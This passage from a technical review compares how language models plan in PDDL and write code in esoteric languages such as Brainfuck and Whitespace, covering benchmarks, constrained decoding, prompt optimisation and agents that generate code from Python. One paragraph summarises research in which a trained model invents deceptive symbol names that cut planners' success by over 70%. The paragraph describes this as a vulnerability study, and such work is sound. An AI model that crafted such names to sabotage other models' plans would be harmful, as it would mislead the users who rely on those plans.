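Gemini recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the renaming, which might have let it use remembered methods. It solved seven fewer problems across those four domains after renaming, the same drop as across the other four, so recognition did not visibly limit the loss. The comparison is rough because luck can move a score by a few problems. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with real ones, though there is no obvious reason why random names would help.

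Renaming also leaves PDDL's keywords for actions, preconditions and effects unchanged, and a model trained on PDDL can already interpret them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can handle new vocabulary in a familiar language, which is much easier than handling a new language.

How much renaming lowers performance depends on the names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, the tested model's rate of correct plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as researchers renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

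Names chosen to deceive a model can be much worse than typical meaningless ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to invent deceptive names, rewarding it when the model under attack produced a failed plan. These names cut planning success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy problems, and the attack also worked on models with other architectures. Gemini's result of 231 therefore shows that it can handle typical meaningless names, but not how it would do with names chosen to confuse it.

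Models may handle meaningless strings more easily than ordinary words with the wrong meaning. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to track the state of a game over several steps from its formal rules. Renaming the terms lowered their scores only mildly across 35 games. The paper suggests that meaningless names force a model to rely on the rules because they carry no familiar associations that could influence its reasoning.

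Renaming no longer hinders some models much on small planning problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) includes a test on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them with disguised names. When prompted directly, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% on average, but GPT-5.4 did much worse, so a recent frontier model won't necessarily do well.

### Eighty exercises in five odd languages

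EsoLang-Bench uses languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Besides Brainfuck and Shakespeare, they are Befunge-98, where the program is a grid that execution can move through in four directions; Whitespace, whose only meaningful characters are spaces, tabs and line breaks; and Unlambda, which has no variables and does everything by applying functions to each other. Sharma and Chopra chose them because almost nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on them.

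The 80 problems come in four groups of 20, from Easy (add two integers) to Extra-Hard (find the longest increasing subsequence of a list). A program must produce exactly the right output on six tests that the model does not see beforehand. The algorithms are easy for these models in a familiar language. When four of them wrote the programs in Python, two solved all 80 problems and the other two solved 79 each.

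Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. The simplest gives the model the problem and between about 80 and 140 lines of documentation. A second adds three solved examples. In a third, an interpreter runs the program and returns the errors and outputs, and the model can revise its work up to five times. The last two add a separate critic, or a planner and a critic. These are the best scores by any of the five models, out of 80:

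| Language | Documentation only | Three examples | Interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Brainfuck | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's highest reported score for prompting is 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems. Every solved problem was in the Easy group. Adding a critic to the interpreter feedback made no significant difference (p = 0.803), presumably because the critic was no better at the language than the programmer. Agents that could run their own programs did somewhat better.

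Sharma and Chopra report that including three examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.505), so a difference at least this large would occur about half the time if examples had no effect. Their table implies a smaller gain of about a quarter of a point, from 26 to 31 problems solved across 2,000 combinations of model, language and problem. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a modest benefit, but it would have detected a large one. Drawing eight samples per problem also barely helped. Every frontier model still scored zero in three of the five languages.

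### Doubts about the scores

Sharma and Chopra took the examples in the prompt from the benchmark's own Easy group, so a model could score three points in each language by copying them. Outside Befunge-98, no model given examples scored more than three. In Whitespace, every model scored zero even though the prompt contained solutions to three of the problems. Either the researchers left those problems out of the scoring, although they describe testing on all 80, or the models failed to reproduce programs they had just been given. The second explanation would suggest trouble producing or transmitting the characters more than a failure to learn the language.

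The zeros above the Easy group are also surprising. Sharma and Chopra sorted the problems by how complex the algorithm is in ordinary pseudocode, and this doesn't always match how hard the program is to write in Brainfuck. One Medium problem is to print the characters at even positions in a string. Six characters of Brainfuck do this, counting positions from zero:

```
,[.,,]
```

The program reads a character. As long as there is one, it prints it, reads the next one without printing it, and reads another. It is one comma longer than `,[.,]`, the usual program for echoing a line, and echoing a line is one of the three solved examples in the Brainfuck prompt. No model found the program under any kind of prompting, which is hard to explain by a general inability to reason.

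It is unclear which models the paper tested. Its first version lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the revision replaces them with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Both versions give 24 scores for the three models that changed, in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and 22 of the 24 are identical. Three different models would be very unlikely to match the old scores so closely. The first version may have had the names wrong, or the revision may have attached new names to old results. Until someone reruns the test, its scores are poor evidence about GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular.

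### Programs that parse and programs that don't

The models failed differently depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of the programs had compile errors, which means the interpreter rejected them before running them. Most parsed but crashed or printed the wrong output. In Whitespace and Unlambda, 90% to 100% did not compile. Sharma and Chopra link this difference to the amount of training data. They suggest that a little exposure teaches a model a language's syntax, and that with less it can't write a valid program.

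A typical program of the first kind is this attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads one character into a memory cell and another into the next cell, adds the second to the first and prints the result. This would be a reasonable way to add two bytes, but the input is text such as "5 7", so the second character is the space. The codes for "5" and a space are 53 and 32, so a standard interpreter prints the character with code 85, a capital U. To print the right answer, the program would have to skip the space, turn the digits into numbers, and turn their sum back into the characters "12".

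Sharma and Chopra's project website gives a different breakdown of the errors from their paper. On the website, 83.9% of Brainfuck errors are wrong outputs, while 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors happen while the program runs, often as infinite loops. The paper has many more wrong outputs in Befunge-98. In both, most Befunge-98 programs parse, which is the finding that matters for the argument about training data.

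However, it is very easy to write code that parses in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, so any text with balanced square brackets is a well-formed program, including an English sentence. Befunge-98 will also run almost any arrangement of characters. A low rate of compile errors in these languages is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned them. Unlambda has a much stricter grammar, which may partly explain the difference between the two groups.

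The Whitespace results are harder to interpret. Sharma and Chopra first suggested that tokenizers might be part of the cause, since models often strip or merge runs of spaces. In the revision, they reject this explanation because they found that current tokenizers can reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly. They report that models kept adding visible text, such as an introductory sentence, even when told not to, and that the interpreter rejected the program at the first visible character. But elsewhere in the paper they say that Whitespace ignores visible characters, which is how the language normally works. An interpreter that ignored them might not have made these programs work, because it would read the spaces between English words as commands, but it would have changed the kind of error.

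Shakespeare does not fit the pattern well. It has far fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace, which has 125, so it should be harder if only repositories mattered. But models solved one or two problems in it, and most of its failures are runtime errors, according to the website's figures. The many plays in the training data may have helped. A language's resemblance to other text seems to matter as well as the amount of code written in it.

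### Examples that helped

Sharma and Chopra conclude, in the abstract of a conference version, that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers had models attempt problems in four other languages using documentation and a few examples. People checked the solutions by hand, and the correct ones were added to later prompts as further examples. With DeepSeek's checked solutions in the prompt, accuracy on one test set in Pyth, a very terse language based on Python, rose from 16.67% to 30.82%. The same method raised the HumanEval score in a language called Minipy from 51% to 65%.

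These gains are far larger than any that examples produced in EsoLang-Bench. One difference is that a model that already solves a sixth of the problems can produce correct programs for people to collect as examples, whereas a model that solves nothing in Whitespace cannot. The examples were also better chosen, since Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a few problems analogous to the one at hand, while Sharma and Chopra gave the same three examples for every problem in a language. However, the Pyth solutions came from the same test set that measured the improvement, so the gain would be partly circular if a prompt ever contained the answer to its own problem.

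Activation of earlier learning could also explain the success in Pyth, which is close to Python, and o3-mini's gains from examples in MoonBit, which resembles Rust. Whether examples teach the model something new or activate its earlier learning of something similar makes little difference to someone who wants a working program, but it matters for predicting where examples will fail. They seem most likely to fail in languages unlike any the model has learned.

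### Why planning went better

Familiar notation probably accounts for much of the difference between the benchmarks, since PDDL is decades old and the planning prompt includes examples of it. A plan is also easy to write down because it is a list of actions whose names the model can copy from the problem, so nearly all the difficulty is in choosing them. A Brainfuck program has to express the whole solution in eight symbols, and the model must keep track of what each memory cell holds as it writes. Renaming the objects in a planning problem does not remove this advantage.

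The token budget for reasoning may also matter. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens per planning problem, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Changing the names also lengthens reasoning in smaller models. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve Blocksworld problems with misleading names, substantially more than with the normal names. In *EvoPlan* (2026), which uses a language model inside an evolutionary search for plans, the misleading names made Qwen3-32B's reasoning so long that the researchers had to raise its token budget for each call. Adding more rounds of search did not make up for a smaller budget per call.

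In the revised EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra limit each answer to 32,000 tokens, about half of Gemini's limit in the planning test. If the limit included reasoning, it could have cut some attempts short. It didn't hinder the models in Python, but Python solutions need much less working out. Sharma and Chopra leave the effect of more computing to future work, so nobody has tested whether a higher limit would raise the scores.

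Extra reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better results on local questions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Both helped little with questions about the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts every plan must make true at some point. The largest model had 27 billion weights, so the result may not hold for Gemini or GPT-5. It is consistent with the results for fine-tuned planners whose plans were legal but did not reach the goal.

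The esoteric languages could be hard for models because models have seen so little of them, or because the languages are hard to program in. The perfect Python scores show that the algorithms are easy, but an easy algorithm can be much harder to write in Brainfuck. The factorial problem, for instance, is a short loop in Python. It allows inputs up to 10, and 10! is 3,628,800, but a Brainfuck cell in this benchmark only holds a number from 0 to 255. The Brainfuck program therefore has to spread the answer over several cells, carry between them as in long multiplication, and print the result digit by digit.

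Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't make frontier models collapse. Google's systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a faster way to multiply small matrices, tasks surely harder than reversing a string. This reply is not very convincing, because those systems worked in notations that suit them, some with an enormous amount of search, and their success at hard mathematics is weak evidence of how hard it is to write Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra accept that their data can't establish the cause. They suggest training models on an invented language, varying how much of it the models see while keeping the complexity of its syntax constant.

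Ordinary languages with little public code partly test the effect of scarce data alone, because nobody designed them to be awkward. Scarcity seems to lower scores a lot in these languages too. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.81% of problems in Python, 24.31% in Erlang and 20.82% in Racket. Most failures in the less popular languages were compile errors, while those in popular languages were mostly wrong answers or crashes. Giagnorio and colleagues likewise found mostly grammar errors in Gleam and MoonBit. Scarce data can therefore produce very low scores even when the language isn't strange. Esoteric languages are strange and also have little public code, and EsoLang-Bench can't separate the two effects.

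Even within one rare language, results depend on how much of the language a task requires. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating very long algebraic formulas that is used mainly in particle physics. Two of its three test sets depend on idioms peculiar to FORM. Without documentation, no model wrote a well-formed program on either set, including GLM-5.2, a model with 756 billion weights, on the larger one. On the third set, whose problems are closer to general symbolic programming, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 46.9%. A single score for FORM would hide this difference, and the same may be true of other rare languages.

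Newer models have not settled the question. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a rerun of their benchmark for November 2026, but no results for newly released models under plain prompting seem to have appeared by early December. For planning, *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topological puzzles instead of PDDL. GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average in the main test, at 49.8%. Even on the easy level it solved 81.87%, compared with 99.87% for people. None of the openly available models accessed through hosting services averaged more than 1%, roughly the score from choosing legal moves at random. Strong results on PDDL problems evidently don't carry over to every kind of planning.

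## Alternatives to asking directly: grammars, tuned prompts and generated programs

In most of the tests so far, the model had to write the plan or program itself from a prompt written by a person. Users who can't change a model's weights have other options. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the target language's grammar, but it guarantees little beyond well-formed output. Automatic prompt optimization repeatedly revises the prompt to raise a measured score. The most successful option so far is to ask the model for a program in a familiar language, usually Python, that helps find the plan or generates the code in the unfamiliar language.

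### Blocking tokens that break the grammar

A constrained decoder runs a parser alongside the model. Before each token, the parser works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed program. The decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

```
q(token) = p(token) / Z   if some well-formed program starts with text + token
q(token) = 0              otherwise
```

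Here p is the model's own probability and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. For example, after `(stack a`, a grammar for Blocksworld plans permits a second block's name but not a closing bracket. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main practical difficulty is that the model's tokens don't match the language's symbols. One token may hold half a keyword or parts of two symbols.

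A grammar defines which texts are possible but has no information about what is true when an action runs. In the three-block problem, `(pick-up a)` is a grammatical first action, but it fails because C is on A. Some newer methods add such information. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) restricts names to those that exist at that point in the program, such as the columns of a database or the functions of a library. This rules out invented function names, a common error in private languages. The paper's term for the result, "semantic correctness", is too generous, because a program can use only real functions and still compute the wrong thing. The validator that Rossetti and colleagues added to PlanGPT went further by blocking every illegal action, but many of the resulting plans still did not reach the goal.

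Masking can also distort the probabilities of a model's outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. If the model assigns every string equal probability, each of the 17 well-formed strings should appear with probability 1/17. But the mask checks only whether a first digit can begin a well-formed string, not how many such strings it begins. The decoder therefore picks 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

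Researchers disagree about whether constraints make more programs correct. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforced TypeScript's type rules as well as its grammar. Compile errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, and more programs passed their tests. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found that the same method, on the same six models, did worse than unconstrained decoding in almost every setting. At the lowest temperature, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them.

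Biagiola and colleagues blame gaps in the constraints, which reject some valid TypeScript, such as a call to a function that the program defines later. The model then has to continue with less likely tokens, and often writes until it reaches the time or token limit. But Qwen reached a limit on only 3.5% of the problems, so most of the ten points it lost must have come from programs it finished. Constrained decoding did help when the constraints covered the whole grammar, by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion weights and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Anyone who constrains output in a private language therefore needs its complete grammar, since an approximate one may make the results worse.

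A mask should help more in a language where most errors are grammatical, but the gain can still be small. Only about 3% of GPT-4o's well-formed programs for the hard Gleam problems were correct. If a mask made every program well-formed, and the additional well-formed programs were correct as often as the others, GPT-4o's score would rise from 1% to about 3%.

A mask ensures that the program can still be finished, but the model may run out of tokens first, which can leave the output malformed. The method in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) guides decoding by the distance to a complete output. It was the only method in the paper's comparison whose output parsed every time.

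### Grammars in the prompt

A grammar can also go into the prompt. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model that wasn't trained on a private language has probably been trained on many written grammars, for instance in computer science textbooks. Putting the full grammar above the examples made no difference in their preliminary experiments, but giving each example only the rules that its answer uses helped. For a new question, the model first writes the rules it predicts the answer will need, then writes an answer that follows them.

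They tested this with Codex on small query languages, using 32 solved examples in the prompt. GeoQuery has questions about US geography, and Overnight-Blocks has questions about a world of blocks. The figures show the share of queries that returned the right result.

| Method | GeoQuery (%) | Overnight-Blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 81.5 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary examples, constrained decoding | 81.8 | 54.7 |
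| Grammar prompting | 87.5 | 57.4 |
| Grammar prompting, constrained decoding | 88.9 | 60.9 |
| Correct rules supplied, constrained decoding | 96.8 | 96.5 |

Constrained decoding added almost nothing to ordinary prompting, so grammar errors were not limiting Codex's performance. The last row shows how much the results depend on choosing the right grammar rules. Its score is not a realistic target, though, because the rules for a single answer reveal which functions it calls.

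The test closest to a task missing from the training data removed eight functions from all the examples, so that they appeared only in the full grammar. Success on GeoQuery questions was 63.3% with ordinary prompting and 90.8% with grammar prompting. However, the functions had names such as "smallest" and "count", which reveal what they do. Grammar prompting did not improve results on SQL or regular expressions, which the model had probably learned in pretraining.

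Wang and colleagues also tried the method on planning, combining GPT-3.5 with a conventional search. GPT-3.5 wrote a grammar listing the actions it predicted the plan would need, and the search considered only those. In Depot, one of three domains, this raised the success rate from 40% to 80% when the search could also use ready-made combinations of actions. The search ensures that the plan is correct. The model narrows the options, so if it leaves out a necessary action, the search can't find a plan.

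### Prompts that a program revises

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the work of improving a prompt. Their program keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only a simple one, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training problems.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and answers, and any messages from the checker, such as compiler errors.
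3. Ask a language model to diagnose in writing what went wrong, and to revise the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same problems. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a larger validation set.

Step 1 favors prompts that have the best score on many validation problems, but a prompt that has the best score on only one can still be chosen. A prompt that is mediocre overall may contain a useful lesson if it solves a problem no other prompt can solve. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 when the program always revised the best prompt.

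Reinforcement learning uses only a score from each attempt, whereas GEPA also uses the error message. On six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, the average score was 45.2% with the original prompts, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA. Reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA only on competition mathematics, by 38% to 32%. It used 24,000 attempts per task. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, but they count attempts only until GEPA found its best prompt. Over complete runs, GEPA used about six times fewer attempts on average.

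None of the six tasks involved an unfamiliar language. The closest test was a separate experiment in which GPT-4o wrote kernels for a recent AMD processor. Kernels are the small programs that do the heavy computation on a chip. The model could revise each kernel up to ten times using compiler errors and speed measurements. The score was vector utilization, or how fully a kernel uses the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic.

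| Method, all with GPT-4o | Mean vector utilization (%) |
|---|---|
| Up to ten revisions | 4.25 |
| With retrieved passages from manuals | 16.33 |
| With retrieval and an older prompt optimizer | 19.03 |
| With one prompt from GEPA, no retrieval | 26.85 |
| With GEPA's full search, no retrieval | 30.52 |

This is a big improvement for a model whose weights didn't change, but it doesn't show that tuned prompts work better than training for unfamiliar hardware, because nobody trained a model for comparison. GEPA also tuned its prompts on the same kernels it was scored on. And "no retrieval" applies only to the final runs. While revising the prompts, GEPA could look up manual sections matching a compiler error, so knowledge from the manual could end up in the prompt.

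An error message can be informative even when every attempt scores zero, which is an advantage over reinforcement learning. But step 4 adds a revised prompt to the pool only if the score rises, so all-or-nothing scoring discards a revision that fixes only one of three errors. Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, would probably work better for a language in which the model starts at zero.

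### Programs that plan

A rule that fits on one page may generate a plan of a thousand actions. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked GPT-4 for a Python function that would solve every problem in a domain. The prompt contained the domain file and two example problems without solutions. GPT-4 summarised the domain, proposed a strategy that did not use search, and then wrote the function. The researchers ran the function on up to ten training problems. If it crashed, ran too long, or returned a malformed or incorrect plan, they sent GPT-4 the error and asked for a correction, up to four times.

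They repeated this ten times in each of seven domains and tested every program on 30 larger problems.

| Domain | Full method (%) | No corrections (%) | Meaningless names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100 | 62 | 11 |
| Delivery | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Gripper | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Ferry | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Heavy | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Spanner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In Heavy, the most informative domain, the task is to stack items in a box so that each one rests on a heavier one. Silver and colleagues invented the domain for this experiment, so it can't have been in GPT-4's training data. The training problems had 3 to 10 objects and the test problems had 100 to 250, which makes no difference to a program that sorts the items by weight. The fine-tuned planners, by contrast, mostly failed once plans were longer than those they had trained on.

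But the programs depended heavily on names. With meaningless names, GPT-4 solved nothing in the Heavy domain, much as Codex had failed in the Dressed domain. GPT-4 seems to have identified a sorting problem from words like "heavier" and then written sorting code it had already learned. This is fine for practical use, since real domains usually have sensible names.

Passing thirty test problems can't prove that a program works on every problem in its domain. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) points out that PDDL can't specify which problems belong to a domain's intended set, so a proof of completeness has no precise set of problems to cover. A user can still check each plan with VAL before acting on it.

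Some domains, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, have no simple strategy, so a solver generally has to search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, left the search to a conventional planner and asked models only for a heuristic, a Python function that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. The planner uses greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

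The Blocksworld heuristic selected from DeepSeek-R1's attempts adds 1 for every block out of place, plus 2 for each block on top of it. In the three-block problem, A and B are out of place and C sits on A, so the estimate is (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Of the two legal first actions, unstacking C from A lowers the estimate to 2, while picking up B leaves it at 4. The search therefore tries unstacking C first, which is the right choice.

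A bad heuristic can make the search slow, but it can't produce an incorrect plan, because the planner applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal. Plans can be longer than necessary, though. For each of eight domains, Corrêa and colleagues requested 25 heuristics with the same prompt and kept the one that solved the most training problems. DeepSeek-R1's 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total.

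The selected DeepSeek-R1 heuristics solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 324 for the best of six general-purpose heuristics in Fast Downward and 371 for a specialised machine-learning method. They did this even though they ran in a slow teaching planner written in Python, while the others ran in fast C++ code. But their lead over the best general-purpose heuristic comes from Blocksworld and Spanner. In the other six domains combined, they solved 13 fewer problems than it did.

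When the same researchers later prompted DeepSeek-R1 for plans directly, it solved 44% of the problems, compared with 52% when it wrote heuristics. The domains and the size of the largest problems were similar, but the problems were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% when prompted directly. A fair comparison of the two methods would need Gemini to write heuristics too.

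The idea also works beyond PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), models wrote Rust heuristics for problems with numerical quantities, and the resulting planner often matched the leading numeric planners. All these methods need a formal description of the domain, as fine-tuning does, but they don't need thousands of solved problems.

### Agents that write generators

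The same approach works for programming languages, where a Python program can write code in the unfamiliar language. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave coding agents the problems from EsoLang-Bench in four of the benchmark's five languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

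Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order, in a folder where it could save files and run commands. It had a short reference card for the language and could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times. It could submit up to three answers per problem, and solved the problem if one of them passed all six hidden tests. This table gives the number of problems solved, out of 80 per language, and the mean percentage.

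| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3 |

For each combination of agent and language, the counts from two repeat sessions differed by at most two problems. The Kimi row may be mislabeled, since the paper's list of settings gives its model identifier as Kimi K2 Thinking.

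The fourth Brainfuck problem shows how the strongest agents worked. It asks for the sum of two integers, the task on which a typical prompted program adds character codes instead of numbers. Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the submission failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and this version passed. A much simplified generator looks like this:

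```
code, pos = "", 0

def goto(cell):
    global code, pos
    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell)
    pos = cell

def add_into(src, dst):      # adds src to dst and empties src
    global code
    goto(src); code += "[-"
    goto(dst); code += "+"
    goto(src); code += "]"
```

Calling `add_into(3, 0)` at the start produces `>>>[-<<<+>>>]`. The Python code tracks the pointer's position, so the agent doesn't have to count arrows. Opus built functions for copying cells, testing conditions and storing numbers as decimal digits, and reused them in later problems. When a program failed, Opus could correct the Python and generate the Brainfuck again. Its instructions didn't suggest this method.

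Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by forbidding them. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. The generators did not need to be written in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77; with Rust generators, they solved 55 and 79. The ban may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers enforced it by removing access to the command line, which probably also kept the agents from scripting their own tests.

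Sharma and colleagues write on their project website that the agents solved Whitespace problems without a generator, but according to the paper's appendix, Opus built one before its first submission. The appendix also explains that ordinary text editing tends to corrupt Whitespace programs. But the language itself is simple enough once a script writes the spaces and tabs. This may be why every prompted model scored zero in Whitespace while even Haiku, which solved almost nothing in Brainfuck, solved 65 problems as an agent.

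### Written advice and working code

If the weaker agents only lacked the idea of using a generator, telling them about it should have helped. Sharma and colleagues wrote up Opus's methods as advice for them, including which functions to build and how to store numbers. In another condition, they added helper code from the stronger agents' sessions, but no solutions to the problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone / advice / advice and code | Befunge-98: alone / advice / advice and code |
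|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 / 12 / 64 | 64 / 66 / 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 / 8 / 53 | 11 / 15 / 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 3 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 4 |

Advice alone changed little. With the code, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 mini came close, while Haiku still solved almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle group understood the strategy but could not build the tools for it. This is convincing for Brainfuck, although the code also did much of the hard work by handling the decimal arithmetic and printing that many of the problems need.

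The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The helper code was only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter, yet GPT-5.4 mini went from 15 solved problems to 64 with it. A lack of tools for building generators therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the Python simulator made it easier to test many candidate programs at once, or described the language more precisely than the reference card.

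More computing did not make up for the lack of a good method. Raising the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited improved Opus's results in both languages and Sonnet's only in Befunge-98, while Haiku stayed near zero. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used.

### Comparing agents with prompted models

The agents' score of 99.7% isn't directly comparable with the prompted models' scores, which never exceeded 9 of the 80 problems in any language, because the two experiments measure different things. The prompted models could revise a program at most five times, and only under some of the prompts. The agents had unlimited test runs and three graded submissions, and they could reuse code from earlier problems and use Python to generate their answers. They also had a reference card with a warning that numbers arrive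 as characters, and they didn't have to attempt Unlambda. The models differ too, and it is uncertain which ones produced the prompt-only scores.

The best prompted model solved 5 Brainfuck problems. The two strongest agents solved 27 and 29 when generators were banned and they had to write the code directly, and 64 and 79 when generators were allowed. By this rough comparison, generators seem to account for more of the improvement than the rest of the agents' setup, at least in Brainfuck.

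The prompt-only scores are still a fair measure of how well those models write an unfamiliar language unaided, but they are a poor guide to what a user can get done, because most people who need a program in such a language also have an interpreter for it. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they needed no fine-tuning on the languages. But the agents may already have known something about the four languages, since all are public and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that they were absent from the training data.

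Generators may also help less in the languages that companies use. Brainfuck is hard mainly because of its bookkeeping, which a Python program can handle. In a language like Gleam, much of the difficulty is knowing the grammar, types and libraries, and an agent would need that knowledge to write the generator too. The agent could learn some of it from documentation and compiler errors, so running code may be more useful there than generating it with another program.

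## Shorter plans and faster programs: experiments that score optimality

The agents that generated Brainfuck from Python only had to pass their tests, however long their programs were. Several other experiments also score the length of plans or the speed of programs, which matter when trucks have to carry out the plan or the program runs millions of times a day. Some of these experiments give prompted and trained models the same number of attempts, which few of the earlier comparisons did.

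### Why a shortest plan is hard to prove

One run of VAL shows whether a plan works, but to prove that a plan is the shortest possible, a planner has to rule out every shorter one. It can rule out many at once. If a partial plan has used 5 actions and the goal is provably at least 4 actions away, every plan that begins with it has at least 9 actions. In large problems, though, this kind of test still leaves far too many partial plans to check.

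Even in Blocksworld, where correct plans are easy to find, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem. Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 problems in each of four domains in *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*. The planner Fast Downward could solve all of them within 20 minutes when it stopped at the first plan it found. When it was set to find a shortest plan and given 48 hours per problem, it succeeded on every problem in Labyrinth, a puzzle with sliding rows of paths, but on only 63% in Blocksworld, 49% in Sokoban and 17% in Logistics.

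Since the true minimum is often unknown, planning researchers usually compare a plan with the best one anybody has found:

```
score = cost of best known plan / cost of this plan
score = 0 if there is no correct plan
```

For the three-block problem, the six-action plan scores 6/6 = 1, the eight-action plan scores 6/8 = 0.75, and the incorrect four-action plan scores 0. An average of these scores combines how many problems a planner solves with how short its plans are. A planner that finds the shortest plan for half the problems and no plan for the rest averages 0.5, and so does one that solves every problem with plans twice as long as necessary.

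A fine-tuned model learns any detours in its training plans. Plansformer was trained on shortest plans, which probably helps explain why so many of its correct plans were optimal. For most domains, though, nobody can compute enough shortest plans to train a model.

### Training a model on its own best plans

To measure what good data can achieve, Gieselmann and colleagues at Amazon first trained a small transformer from scratch on nearly a million Blocksworld problems with 3 to 100 blocks. A solver built only for Blocksworld supplied the shortest plans. Finding these plans is NP-hard in the worst case, but a specialised solver can still handle many large problems. The model wrote ten plans for each test problem, and the researchers kept the shortest valid one. For up to 25 blocks, almost all of these plans were optimal. For 26 to 100 blocks, 39% were optimal, and the average plan was only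 1.65% longer than necessary.

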